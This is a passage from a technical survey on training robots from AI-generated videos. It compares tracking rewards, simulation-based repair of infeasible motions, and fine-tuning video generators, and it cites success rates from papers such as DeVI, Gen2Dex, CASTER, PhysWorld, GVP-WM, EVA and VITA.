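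Training maximises total reward, so the policy may earn less in one frame to earn more later. In one of IRIS's generated videos, a bowl rises before the fingers have closed around it. In a simulator, the bowl would stay on the table until something lifted it. The policy would lose some reward while it grasped the bowl, but could then catch up with the video.

This reward measures how closely the robot imitates one generated clip, not how the generator would assess the robot's behaviour. The system samples the clip before training and doesn't use the generator again. If the clip shows a hand lifting the can by its handle, a robot that waters the plant perfectly while holding the can by its base will score badly. A different clip would give a different reward. Rewording the instruction after the clip is sampled would not change the reward, though it could change a direct score.

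### Following a generated person

*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) presents GenMimic, a policy for humanoid robots. Motion recovered from generated videos was too noisy for training, so GenMimic learns to follow 8,123 motion-capture recordings of real people. At test time, other software reconstructs the generated person's motion in 3D and retargets it to the robot. The policy's goals are the resulting *keypoints*, which are positions on the robot's body such as the hands and feet. The policy needs no extra training for a new clip.

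The reward gives each keypoint $j$ its own weight:

$$r_t = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_j w_j\,\|p_{t,j} - \hat{p}_{t,j}\|^2\Big), \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ and $\hat{p}_{t,j}$ are the actual and reference positions, and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance. The weights are larger for end effectors such as the hands than for the lower body, where generated motion is less accurate. Another training term encourages the policy to respond to mirrored situations with mirrored actions, which helps when the motion on one side of the body is noisy.

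The test set contains 428 clips from Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-Predict2. A simulated attempt succeeds if the robot stays upright and within half a metre of the reference. A basic policy that received joint angles as goals succeeded in 23.8% of attempts, and one that received keypoints succeeded in 40.0%. Weighting the keypoints raised the second policy's success rate to 77.4%, and adding the symmetry term raised it to 86.8%.

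All four policies had access to the exact state of the simulation, which a real robot doesn't have. The version of GenMimic without this information succeeded in only 29.8% of attempts, though the best comparable earlier policy succeeded in 7.5%. Most of the drop seems to come from the robot drifting away from its intended position. Over complete motions, both versions had an average keypoint error of about 6.8 cm relative to the robot's own body, but the error in absolute position was 20.5 cm with the exact state and 62.5 cm without it.

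On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, GenMimic attempted 43 actions, with two to six trials of each. It succeeded every time on the 12 actions performed in place, such as waving and reaching. Success averaged 40% for actions that included steps, 41% for those with turns and 60% for those with walking. A trial counted as a success if the motion looked right and the robot didn't stumble excessively. The half-metre limit used in simulation didn't apply. The trials didn't test object manipulation. GenMimic's policy receives no information about objects, and its training data excludes motions that involve them.

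### Hands in 3D and objects in 2D

*DeVI* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) trains simulated people with movable fingers to pick up and use objects. Wan generates a clip from a rendered image of a simulated person and object. DeVI reconstructs the person's motion in 3D but keeps the object's motion as tracked points in the 2D image, because depth estimates were too unreliable. In a test on 100 motion-capture sequences, RIGVid's method misplaced the object by an average of 40 cm, and the best of the three methods tested misplaced it by 22 cm.

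DeVI's reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{human}} \cdot R_{\text{object}} \cdot R_{\text{contact}}, \qquad R_{\text{object}} = \exp\!\big(-0.001\,\|\hat{x}_t - x_t\|^2\big)$$

The human term compares joint positions, speeds and angles in 3D. In the object term, $\hat{x}_t$ gives the pixel positions of points tracked in the clip, and $x_t$ gives the pixel positions where the same camera would see those points on the simulated object. This term is 0.90 if the points are typically 10 pixels off, and 0.08 if they are typically 50 pixels off.

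Many 3D positions look the same in a 2D image, so the object term can't determine depth by itself. But the simulated object starts in a known position and moves only when something touches it, and the hand has its own 3D path to follow. Together, these constraints usually keep the object's path plausible.

Multiplying the terms also keeps the reward low if the policy copies the person's movements but leaves the object on the table, because a very low object term lowers the whole product. If the terms were added, the policy could still earn much of the reward this way.

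DeVI successfully imitated nine of ten generated clips. When Kim and colleagues kept the human motion but took the 3D object paths from three other methods, including RIGVid, the policies succeeded on only one clip for each method. DeVI also succeeded on only one clip without the step that aligns the reconstructed hands with the object. In a larger set of 15 clips, DeVI failed only on a book lying flat on the table, because the fingers couldn't get underneath it. Each clip needs its own policy, and training on a 263-frame clip took about 20 hours on one graphics card.

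The real-robot demonstration is less direct. Kim and colleagues generated videos from a first-person view and used the recovered targets to optimise a hand trajectory in simulation. A real arm and hand then replayed that trajectory open loop, rather than running a policy trained with the tracking reward. The robot picked up and placed several everyday objects, but Kim and colleagues give no success rate.

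### Learning corrections to a recovered motion

The simulator may allow a good solution that training never finds. A robot hand has many joints, and it gets little useful feedback about moving an object until it has a stable grip. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gen2Dex*, use the recovered motion as a starting point and learn corrections to it. The target position of the wrist is

$$p_t = p_t^{\text{ref}} + S\,a_t$$

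where $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the position recovered from the clip, $a_t$ is the policy's output, with values between −1 and 1, and $S$ limits the size of the correction. The wrist's orientation gets a similar correction. The fingers can move away from the reference more freely, since their exact positions matter most for contact. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for following the object, following the hand and avoiding jerky movements. PhysWorld also learns corrections in simulation, but works from a reconstruction of a real scene.

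Gen2Dex first trains the policy from a state near the end of the task, with the object already in the hand, and moves the starting point earlier as the policy improves. The states recovered from the video often have fingers inside the object, so Gen2Dex searches for nearby hand positions that hold the object stably in the simulator and starts from those.

With this method, Gen2Dex solved nine of ten simulated tasks. It solved five when training started from random points in the task and two when it always started at the beginning. When Qiu and colleagues kept the backward order but started from the unrepaired states, it solved none.

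They then replayed the optimised trajectories on a real arm with a five-fingered hand. The robot picked up a bottle, lifted a kettlebell, hung a mug on a rack and fitted a piece onto a toy tower. Someone had to place each object by hand to match its simulated position. Qiu and colleagues give no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the trajectories can work on a real robot, but not how reliably.

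### Comparing the two videos directly

Albaba, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NIL*, skip 3D reconstruction altogether. They generate a clip of a robot walking, starting from a picture of the simulated robot, then compare it with video of the robot's attempts in the simulator. The reward is

$$R_t = -\alpha\,\|z_t^{\text{clip}} - z_t^{\text{sim}}\| + \beta\,\text{IoU}_t + \gamma P_t$$

A pretrained video network converts eight frames from each video into lists of numbers, $z_t^{\text{clip}}$ and $z_t^{\text{sim}}$, that summarise what the frames show. $\text{IoU}_t$ is the area where the robot's outlines in the two videos overlap, divided by their combined area. $P_t$ penalises high torques, jerky movements, sliding feet and excessive tilting, and the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms. The reward still measures similarity to one sampled clip, even though a neural network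 helps to compute it.

NIL scored higher than AMP, a method trained on 25 motion-capture demonstrations, on three of four simulated robots. On a scale where an expert scores 400, NIL scored 396 to AMP's 394 on the Unitree H1 humanoid, 353 to 231 on Talos, and 361 to 287 on a four-legged robot. NIL scored lower than AMP on the Unitree G1, 357 to 393.

This score measures speed and stability, so it is a weak test of imitation. On the H1, a policy trained only on $P_t$, with no video comparison, scored 364. Comparing the policies' gaits with motion-capture data gives better evidence that the clip helped. The policy trained on the full reward had an error of 46.4, about half the 93.5 of the policy trained only on $P_t$. Albaba and colleagues tested NIL only on walking in simulation.

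### When the clip shows the wrong thing

A tracking reward can't correct a mistake in what the clip shows. When Albaba and colleagues used an older version of Kling, the robot learned an unbalanced gait with uneven leg movements. Its score was close to that of the robot trained with the newer version, though its walk looked much worse.

In one of DeVI's clips, a person drinks from a Coke bottle with the cap still on. The policy reproduces the bottle's movement with an average error of less than four pixels. Kim and colleagues count this as a success because they set out to imitate the movement of rigid objects, though it would be a failure if judged by the instruction "drink from the bottle".

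The same would happen with the clip that RIGVid's filter rejected, in which a hand holds a spatula but leaves it beside the pan. A policy imitating that clip could earn nearly full reward by leaving the spatula there. The reward would rise during training even though the policy was learning the wrong task, so the system has to check the clip against the instruction before training starts. This check matters more for DeVI than for direct replay, because a bad clip can waste a day of training.

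Checking the result separately also helps. Qiu and colleagues use a different test for each task, such as whether the robot has raised the kettlebell at least 10 cm. But someone has to write these tests, which is some of the work that generating a demonstration was supposed to avoid.

### When close tracking misses the contact

With $k = 100$, a hand that stays one centimetre from its reference position still earns 99% of the tracking reward. But if that centimetre is a gap between the fingers and the watering can's handle, the hand can't lift the can.

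Tracking the object as well reveals this failure, but only after the object should have moved. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy will find the right grasp. One of Gen2Dex's tasks is to pass a drill from the right hand to the left. The left hand has to open, close around the handle at the right moment and take the drill as the right hand lets go. Policies trained with the three methods Qiu and colleagues compared with theirs ended up holding the drill with both hands. Gen2Dex started some training attempts after the handover, which gave its policy experience of the state it needed to reach.

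Average tracking scores can hide these failures. SPIDER, one of the three methods, averaged 67.1 for following the object's path on the generated-video tasks, compared with 76.2 for Gen2Dex. Yet Qiu and colleagues report that the methods other than Gen2Dex failed on most of the tasks illustrated in the paper.

DeVI rewards contact explicitly. A VLM checks each frame of the clip and sets $\psi_t$ to 1 if the person is clearly touching the object, and to 0 otherwise. One part of the contact reward is then

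$$R_{\text{force}} = (1 - \psi_t) + \psi_t\,\Psi_t$$

where $\Psi_t$ is the fraction of force sensors on the simulated hand that register contact, averaged over both hands if both take part. When the clip shows no contact, this term is 1 and has no effect. When it does show contact but no sensor registers any, the term is 0, and so is the entire reward for that moment. The policy can no longer score well by hovering a centimetre from the handle.

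But $\psi_t$ doesn't specify where the hand should touch the object or how firmly to hold it. The other reward terms help mainly with position. When Kim and colleagues replayed their trajectories on the real robot, they had to tighten its grip at the moment of contact to hold the object firmly.

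## When the generated motion cannot be executed

Grip force is one of several things that can keep a robot from executing a recovered motion. A motion is *physically feasible* for a given robot if the robot can perform it within its joint limits, without unwanted collisions, and with the contacts the task needs.

### Impossible motions and wrong ones

Some clips show events that no command could produce. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, give examples from Wan 2.1. In one task, a simulated agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target position, but the block changes shape partway through the clip. In a navigation task, the agent appears in two places in the same frame.

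Other clips get contact wrong. An object may move before anything touches it, like the bowl in IRIS's video that rises before the fingers close. Solid objects may also pass through each other, as when fingers sink into the handle of the watering can. *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports missing contact and interpenetration in clips generated for a real two-armed robot.

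A path that suits a person may also be out of a robot's reach. Each arm in Wang and colleagues' setup reaches about 63 cm, so it couldn't follow a generated hand that picks up a can 70 cm away. Even when the path is within reach, the robot can hit an obstacle, because its elbow sweeps through space that a human arm would leave free.

The generated motion can also be too fast for the robot. The first joint of the same arms turns at up to 180 degrees a second, or about 11 degrees per frame at 16 frames a second. If the generated arm jumps by 30 degrees from one frame to the next, the joint would have to turn at 480 degrees a second. Slowing the motion down would fix this, but it would not fix a mistake in the order of events, such as a gripper that opens before the can is over the table.

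The video also leaves out forces. In Dai and colleagues' experiments with CASTER, a real kettle rotated in the gripper when the fingers squeezed its handle.

A feasible motion can also do the wrong task, such as leaving the spatula beside the pan. A simulator can detect a collision or a missed grasp without knowing the instruction, but those checks don't catch this error. Repairing an infeasible motion can introduce the same kind of error. If a system shifts the watering can's path to avoid a vase, for example, the spout may no longer be above the plant.

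### How often generators make these errors

Wang and colleagues had people rate generated robot videos for 210 prompts, ten for each of 21 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator. One generator was Wan 2.1, which they had trained further on robot footage, including demonstrations of these tasks. The other was Vidar, a robot video model based on Wan 2.2. The table gives the share of clips that failed each check, calculated from the published pass rates.

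| Fault | Fine-tuned Wan 2.1 | Vidar |
|---|---|---|
| Arm deforms or jumps | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Implausible contact or object motion | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Instruction not followed | 9.5% | 12.4% |
| Any of these, or the task not shown as complete | 31.9% | 37.1% |

Physical errors were much more common than failures to follow the instruction. The first generator was trained on the tested tasks, so it might make more errors on unfamiliar ones.

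Raters also miss some errors that matter to a robot. They found no fault in 68.1% of the fine-tuned Wan model's clips, but the robot completed only 45.8% of trials when an IDM decoded the model's videos. The trials used different clips and the IDM makes its own errors, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the faults raters missed. It is consistent with the AoE result that a few pixels at the point of contact can determine whether a grasp works.

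Mao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model*, measured how often they could reliably recover an object's pose from a generated clip. Among general-purpose generators, they could do so for 70% of clips from Veo 3, but only 4% from CogVideoX1.5 and 2% from Cosmos-2B. Tesseract, which was trained on robot data, reached 36%. The test measures only whether software can track the object, so a clip that passes may still show a motion the robot can't perform.

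### Keeping only the parts of the motion that matter

Dai and colleagues treat the motion in a clip as a first guess and describe repair as an optimisation problem. Let $a$ be the robot's actions, $x(a)$ the object motion they cause, and $\hat{x}$ the object motion recovered from the video. A function $\phi$ extracts the features of the motion that matter for the task. The robot should find

$$\min_a\ \big\|\phi(x(a)) - \phi(\hat{x})\big\|$$

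subject to two conditions:

$$P(\text{task succeeds}) \ge 1-\epsilon_{\text{sem}}, \qquad P(\text{motion is feasible}) \ge 1-\epsilon_{\text{phys}}$$

The small numbers $\epsilon_{\text{sem}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{phys}}$ are the failure rates the designer will accept. Because the conditions are separate, a smooth, collision-free motion that fails to water the plant doesn't count as a solution.

$\phi$ determines how much freedom the robot has. If $\phi$ keeps every position of the object, the robot has to copy the whole path, including any tracking errors. But when someone carries a glass of water to a table, the exact route hardly matters as long as the glass stays upright. A narrower $\phi$ could keep the glass's tilt and final position and leave the rest free.

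CASTER checks feasibility in a *digital twin*, a physics simulation reconstructed from the real scene. A safety margin allows for differences between the simulation and the scene. If the real bowl is never more than 1 cm from its simulated position, a path that clears the simulated bowl by 1 cm won't hit the real one. But choosing the margin requires knowing how large the simulator's error can be.

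For each task, CASTER generates several clips and discards those that a VLM judges not to show the task. A language model then names the object relations that matter, such as the position of a mug relative to a coffee pot. At each moment, CASTER takes the median position and mean orientation across the remaining clips, and gives more weight to moments where the clips agree. For example, if the clips show different routes to a plant but the same final position above it, the final position gets more weight.

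This weighting reduces random errors but not shared ones. If the spout stops 3 cm short of the plant in every clip, CASTER will give that wrong position a high weight because the clips agree.

To find a feasible path, CASTER starts with the motion from one clip and generates 1,024 variations, moving points along the path by around 8 cm. It simulates them all, keeps the best 102, and generates the next batch around those. After up to ten rounds, it discards paths that exceed joint limits or press too hard against unrelated objects. The optimisation doesn't check whether the task succeeds. CASTER relies on the VLM to reject wrong clips beforehand, and on small repairs not changing what the motion accomplishes.

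### How good the first guess has to be

Dai and colleagues also derive a condition for when a clip is close enough to repair. Let $\eta$ be the error in the clip's features, meaning their distance from features that would complete the task. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of this error, defined by $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\eta\|^2$, and let $\rho$ be the largest error that the repair can tolerate. Then

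$$P(\text{usable start}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\rho^2}$$

If a fraction $p$ of clips have errors larger than $\rho$, those clips contribute at least $p\rho^2$ to the average squared error. So $p\rho^2$ can't exceed $\sigma^2$, and $p$ can't exceed $\sigma^2/\rho^2$.

Suppose the only error that matters is a single distance, such as how far the spout is from its correct position, and $\sigma$ is 2 cm. If repair can correct errors of up to 5 cm, at least $1 - 4/25 = 0.84$ of clips give a usable start. If it can correct only 2.5 cm, the guaranteed fraction drops to $1 - 4/6.25 = 0.36$. When $\sigma$ is as large as the tolerance $\rho$, the formula gives no useful lower bound.

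These are minimum values, and the true share may be much higher. If the errors lie along one axis and are normally distributed around zero, about 79% of clips would be within 2.5 cm.

Dai and colleagues assume a value of $\rho$ exists for each task but don't measure it, so the bound can't predict how often a robot will succeed. It is more useful for choosing tasks. Carrying an object should tolerate large errors because many routes are possible. Pushing something into a crowded box should tolerate only much smaller errors, because a small change in position can make the object jam.

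### Twelve tasks on a real arm

To test CASTER, Dai and colleagues generated 20 clips for each of 12 tasks with HunyuanVideo-1.5. They chose seven clips per task that had passed the VLM check and compared three methods on them. Direct retargeting copied the object's motion to the gripper without a simulation. Exact tracking searched in a digital twin for a feasible way to reproduce the object's complete path. CASTER used the same search but matched only its weighted task features.

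Direct retargeting had seven trials per task, or 84 in total. The other two methods each had 21 trials per task (three paths from each of seven optimisation runs), or 252 per method.

| Task | Direct retargeting | Exact tracking | CASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move banana into pan | 0.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Pour from cup | 42.9% | 52.4% | 95.2% |
| Place block in basket | 28.6% | 76.2% | 100.0% |
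| Pour from kettle | 57.1% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Put orange on plate | 57.1% | 61.9% | 100.0% |
| Pile up blocks | 0.0% | 9.5% | 57.1% |
| Stack bowls | 14.3% | 28.6% | 100.0% |
| Cover bucket | 42.9% | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| Close lid | 14.3% | 4.8% | 57.1% |
| Pick up without collision | 85.7% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Toast bread | 28.6% | 14.3% | 90.5% |
| Draw on whiteboard | 14.3% | 9.5% | 28.6% |
| **All tasks** | **32.1%** | **42.5%** | **76.6%** |

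Exact tracking, which used a digital twin but still required the robot to copy the whole path, scored 10 points higher than direct retargeting overall. That difference could be chance, and exact tracking did worse on four tasks. Its search often found no feasible path, which counted as a failure. CASTER, which relaxed what the robot had to match, scored 34 points higher than exact tracking overall and did better on every task except the kettle.

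Unlike exact tracking, CASTER ignores some parts of the motion and combines several clips. This experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. CASTER's success also depended heavily on which video generator supplied the clips.

Dai and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to the simulator. The simulated kettle didn't rotate in the gripper as the real one did. The bucket's handle swings on joints, but the digital twin modelled the bucket as one rigid piece. The simulation also gave every object a mass of 80 grams and a static friction coefficient of 4, far higher than for most household objects. That may have made some grasps look more secure than they were.

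Because of such errors, the results alone don't test the bound. The easy pick-and-place tasks reached 100%, as expected from the bound, but the tasks also differed in how accurate the clips and simulation were.

Dai and colleagues used direct retargeting as a stand-in for RIGVid. Its success rate was 32.1%, far below the 85% that Patel and colleagues reported for RIGVid itself. Patel and colleagues tested four other tasks, used Kling v1.6 and tracked objects with scanned 3D models. Dai and colleagues used a different generator and tracked points on the objects' surfaces without scanning them first. They also counted a trial as a failure if the robot hit an unrelated object or tried to exceed its joint limits, and the retargeted motions often caused collisions. The 53-point difference suggests that RIGVid's original result depends on favourable conditions, but it doesn't mean that the result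 was wrong.

### Learning corrections in a digital twin

PhysWorld, by Mao and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to correct the motion. It first builds its digital twin from the photograph and the generated clip, as follows:

1. It estimates depth for every frame and corrects the scale and shift, as Dream2Flow does.
2. An image-to-3D generator produces a complete mesh of each object, including the sides the camera can't see.
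3. Another model fills in the background behind the objects. PhysWorld assumes that any hidden surface supporting an object is flat.
4. A VLM suggests each object's mass and friction from the kind of object it is.
5. The system aligns the scene with gravity and lifts any object that overlaps the surface below it.

The policy then learns corrections to a standard grasp and planned path:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \pi(o_t)$$

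Here $a_t^{\text{base}}$ is the original command, and $\pi(o_t)$ is the correction for the current situation. PhysWorld rewards tracking the object's pose and subtracts from that reward when the gripper moves away from an object it should be holding or when the planner can't find a feasible arm movement. Gen2Dex also learns corrections to a recovered motion, but PhysWorld starts from a grasp planner and doesn't need hand motion from the clip.

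Mao and colleagues tested PhysWorld on ten real tasks, including watering flowers, putting a book on a shelf and sweeping up paper scraps. With ten trials per task, PhysWorld succeeded in 82% of trials and RIGVid in 67%. The difference is about two and a half standard errors if the trials are independent.

Better grasping accounts for most of the improvement. Grasp failures fell from 18% of trials to 3%, and tracking failures from 5% to none. But the digital twin added a new source of error, and 7% of trials failed because the reconstructed scene didn't match the real one. The simulator therefore helped mainly with grasping, which isn't part of the object motion that RIGVid and PhysWorld copy.

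Following the generated hand worked much worse than following the object. When Mao and colleagues mapped the hand's motion to the gripper, the robot shelved the book in 30% of trials and put a shoe in its box in 10%. When the robot followed the object's motion instead, it succeeded in 90% and 80% of trials. Generated hands often appear where they shouldn't or move inconsistently, so a system that relies on them has more errors to correct.

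The CASTER experiment uses exact tracking as a stand-in for PhysWorld, but exact tracking searches for a fixed path and doesn't train a policy to make corrections. The tasks and generators also differed from PhysWorld's. CASTER's lead over exact tracking therefore doesn't show that CASTER is better than PhysWorld.

### Repair with a learned world model

GVP-WM, a method by Ziakas and colleagues, uses a learned world model instead of a physics simulator. The model is trained to predict how an action changes an encoded camera image. GVP-WM gives the video generator the first image and a goal image of the finished scene, then looks for actions that follow the generated video as closely as the world model allows.

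Let $\hat{z}_t$ be the encoding of generated frame $t$, $z_t$ the encoding of the corresponding state in the repaired plan, and $z_g$ the encoding of the goal image. GVP-WM searches for states and actions together:

$$\min_{z,\,a}\ \lambda_v \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left\| \frac{z_t}{\|z_t\|} - \frac{\hat{z}_t}{\|\hat{z}_t\|} \right\|^2 + \lambda_g\,\|z_T - z_g\|^2 + \lambda_r \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|a_t\|^2$$

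subject to $z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$, where $f$ is the world model. (The actual model also receives a few earlier states and actions.) The first term keeps the plan close to the video, the second brings it to the goal, and the third discourages large actions. The constants $\lambda_v$, $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_r$ weight the terms.

At first, the search allows states in the plan to differ from those the world model predicts the actions will produce. It then increases the penalty for this difference until the two match. If one generated frame shows the block in an impossible shape, the plan can depart from that frame and follow the rest. The robot executes part of the plan and then repeats the search from its new position.

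Ziakas and colleagues tested GVP-WM in simulation on Push-T, the block-pushing task, and Wall, the navigation task. They compared it with an IDM that decoded the same videos, and with a planner that used the world model and goal image but no video. Each result covers 50 starting states.

| Method and video | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 steps | Wall, 25 steps | Wall, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
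| Planner with no video | 74% | 28% | 92% | 74% |
| IDM, original Wan 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| GVP-WM, original Wan 2.1 | 56% | 12% | 86% | 76% |
| IDM, fine-tuned Wan 2.1 | 10% | 0% | 40% | 18% |
| GVP-WM, fine-tuned Wan 2.1 | 80% | 30% | 94% | 90% |
| IDM, expert video | 52% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| GVP-WM, expert video | 98% | 72% | 100% | 100% |

GVP-WM did much better than the IDM with generated videos, but on Push-T it did worse with videos from the original Wan model than planning without a video. Removing the video from GVP-WM itself also raised success on the shorter Push-T task from 56% to 68%, though 50 trials are too few to be sure of the difference. A bad clip may start the search in the wrong place or keep pulling the plan towards impossible states. Fine-tuning Wan on 100 demonstrations of each task made the videos useful, but the system then needed demonstrations.

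GVP-WM needed to be able to depart from the generated frames. When Ziakas and colleagues fixed every state to match the fine-tuned model's video and searched only for actions, success on the shorter Push-T task fell from 82% to 12%. GVP-WM also worked despite heavy motion blur. It succeeded in 82% of trials with expert videos blurred by averaging ten frames together, while the IDM almost always failed.

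GVP-WM hasn't yet repaired a video for a real robot. It also needs an image of the finished task, which in these tests came from an expert's successful run. A household robot given only the instruction "water the plant" would have to generate that image too, which could introduce another error.

### Training the generator to make executable motion

With access to the generator's weights, researchers can try to prevent errors instead of repairing them. Wang and colleagues' EVA uses an IDM as a judge. It generates eight clips for each prompt, decodes the robot's joint commands from each one and computes the reward

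$$R = -\big(0.5\,P_{\text{jerk}} + 0.25\,P_{\text{acc}} + 2\,P_{\text{speed limit}} + P_{\text{acc limit}}\big)$$

The first two terms penalise acceleration and *jerk*, which is how quickly acceleration changes. The other two penalise commands that exceed the robot's speed and acceleration limits. Training makes clips with above-average rewards more likely, while another penalty keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. For RoboTwin, training took about six days on eight graphics cards.

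EVA raised success on RoboTwin by about 6.5 points. The share of clips with a plausible arm rose from 70.5% to 91.4%, but the share with plausible contact and object motion rose only from 83.3% to 86.2%. The reward measures the arm's motion, so a clip in which the arm moves smoothly but closes its gripper beside the handle can still score well.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether EVA had only learned to produce clips that suited the IDM used in its training. With a separate IDM, success rose from 43.5% to 49.7%, almost the same gain as with the original.

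Much of the benefit is available without training the generator. On three tasks, Wang and colleagues generated four clips at each planning step and executed the one with the highest reward.

| Method | Success on three tasks |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 53.0% |
| Original generator, decoded commands smoothed | 51.7% |
| Original generator, best of four clips | 63.3% |
| EVA, one clip | 65.0% |

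Picking the best of four generated clips nearly matched EVA, so the original generator could already produce much of the better motion. EVA avoids generating and decoding extra clips each time the robot plans. Smoothing the commands after decoding didn't help, perhaps because it also distorted movements that the task needed.

A generator tuned to be easy to decode could follow instructions less closely, because this reward doesn't depend on the instruction and an arm that hardly moves receives almost no penalty. Wang and colleagues measured instruction following before and after training and found almost no change. Raters passed 90.5% of clips before training and 89.5% after.

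That result applies to a model whose training Wang and colleagues stopped early. With longer training, the reward kept rising while the generator began to produce nearly motionless clips, distorted robots and incorrect contacts. Because the reward could rise despite these problems, the team checked for them on separate validation prompts and stopped training when the clips no longer improved.

The vision-to-action loss, or VITA, gives the generator a more specific target. Zhao, Ye and colleagues train it on recorded robot demonstrations, where they know both the next image and the action that produced it. Let $o_t$ be the current image, $o_{t+i}$ a recorded later image and $\hat{o}_{t+i}$ the generated version. Their frozen IDM, AoE, processes both pairs, and the loss is

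$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VITA}} = \mathbb{E}\big\|f(o_t, \hat{o}_{t+i}) - f(o_t, o_{t+i})\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big\|f(o_t, \hat{o}_{t+i}) - v^{*}\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is AoE's action prediction, in the form used in its flow-matching training, and $v^{*}$ is the correct value for the recorded action. The first term pushes the prediction from the generated image toward the prediction from the real one. The second pushes the prediction from the generated image toward the recorded action. Because training changes only the generator, not AoE, a small error near the gripper can produce a large loss, while a similar error in the background has little effect.

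The generators trained on robot demonstrations of tasks other than the test tasks. On LIBERO, success with Wan 2.2's clips rose from 0.3% to 47.0%, and with Cosmos's from 0.4% to 51.7%. Success with recorded images was 57.0%. In the earlier AoE experiment, Wan needed about 50 demonstrations of each test task to reach 50.0%. So a generator doesn't always need demonstrations of a task to place the gripper accurately, at least when it has trained with VITA on other tasks with the same simulated robot.

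The improvement also held with other IDMs, so the generator had learned more than how to make clips that AoE could decode. On LIBERO-Plus, VITA raised the success rate with Wan's clips from 0.5% to 29.9% when AoE decoded them, from 1.8% to 26.8% with VERA's IDM, and from 0.9% to 30.8% with DreamGen's.

VITA training didn't seem to make Wan's clips less faithful to the task. In blinded ratings, the share that appeared to complete the task rose from 65.0% to 77.5% after the training. Appearance was still a poor guide to whether the robot could execute a clip, because 61.3% of the VITA-trained model's clips that failed on the robot had looked successful.

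Smooth motion explains only part of the gain. Zhao, Ye and colleagues compared several training losses on FastWAM, a model that predicts future images and actions. On unfamiliar LIBERO tasks, its success rate was 11.2% with its usual training, 14.5% with an added penalty for uneven motion and 24.1% with the two VITA terms. This suggests that training a generator on the correct action helps more than favoring smooth ones, although the smoothness penalty wasn't the same as EVA's reward.

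VITA depends on a well-trained IDM. When Zhao, Ye and colleagues used VITA to train LingBot-VA, another model that predicts images and actions, AoE needed somewhere between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of robot data before VITA improved success on LIBERO-Plus. With less data, LingBot-VA did better without VITA.

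## Copying a generated video compared with using the same model as a reward

Repairing a generated video, or training the generator to make better ones, matters only if the robot has to copy a video. Using the same model as a reward doesn't require a finished video. The agent attempts the task, the model scores how well the attempt matches the instruction, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase that score.

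### How a video generator scores an attempt

In 2024, Luo and colleagues introduced Video-TADPoLe, a direct-scoring method. Diffusion training teaches a generator to predict the noise in a noisy clip, and the method relies on this ability.

Suppose a simulated arm is learning to water a plant, and the simulator renders a picture after each action. Video-TADPoLe adds random noise to a short sequence of these pictures and runs the generator's network on the result twice, once with the instruction "water the plant" and once without it. The instruction should help the network predict the noise if the pictures show a watering can tilting over a plant. It should help less, or even make the prediction worse, if the can is lying on the floor.

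Let $\tilde{o}$ be the noisy frames, $\epsilon$ the noise in them, $\ell$ the instruction and $\hat\epsilon$ the network's prediction. The method computes two quantities:

$$A = \big\|\hat\epsilon(\tilde o, \ell) - \hat\epsilon(\tilde o)\big\|^2, \qquad B = \big\|\hat\epsilon(\tilde o) - \epsilon\big\|^2 - \big\|\hat\epsilon(\tilde o, \ell) - \epsilon\big\|^2$$

$A$ measures how much the instruction changes the prediction, and $B$ measures how much the instruction reduces its squared error. Suppose the true noise is a single number, 1, and the prediction without the instruction is 0.6. If the instruction moves the prediction to 0.9, then $A = 0.09$ and $B = 0.16 - 0.01 = 0.15$. If it moves the prediction to 0.3 instead, $A$ is still 0.09 but $B$ falls to $0.16 - 0.49 = -0.33$, so only $B$ penalises frames that the instruction describes badly.

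Each frame belongs to $n$ overlapping windows, and its reward is an average over them:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{symlog}(w_1 A_{t,i}) + \text{symlog}(w_2 B_{t,i})\Big]$$

$A_{t,i}$ and $B_{t,i}$ are the values for that frame in window $i$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The function $\text{symlog}(x)$ equals $\ln(1+x)$ for positive $x$ and $-\ln(1-x)$ for negative $x$, so it shrinks extreme values. With both weights at 1, the reward is about 0.23 for the helpful instruction in the example and about −0.20 for the misleading one.

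With only a little noise, the network could work from the picture alone and would not need the instruction. Luo and colleagues set the noise at level 700 out of 1,000 for their robot-arm tasks, which makes the frames look almost like pure noise to a person. To find such settings, they take one video of an expert and one of a poor attempt, and look for values that give the expert's video the higher reward. They then reuse the settings for new instructions in the same environment.

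Two earlier methods depend much more heavily on expert videos. VIPER trains a video-prediction model on them and rewards the agent when the model gives the agent's next frame a high probability. Diffusion Reward also trains a model on them, but rewards the agent when the model's predictions of the next frames vary little, as they should if the frames so far look like an expert's. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classifies both methods as dependent on demonstrations, and TADPoLe, the version that uses an image generator, as free of them.

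### Adapting one generator for both uses

In 2025 Luo and colleagues tested the same video models as rewards and as planners. Their main generator was AnimateDiff, which adds a motion module to the image generator Stable Diffusion. They tested it with a simulated arm in Meta-World, a benchmark of tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. AnimateDiff's training data included few robots like this arm, so they tried four ways of adapting the model. Most of these methods used 25 expert videos from each of seven tasks. They tested on nine tasks, seven of them new.

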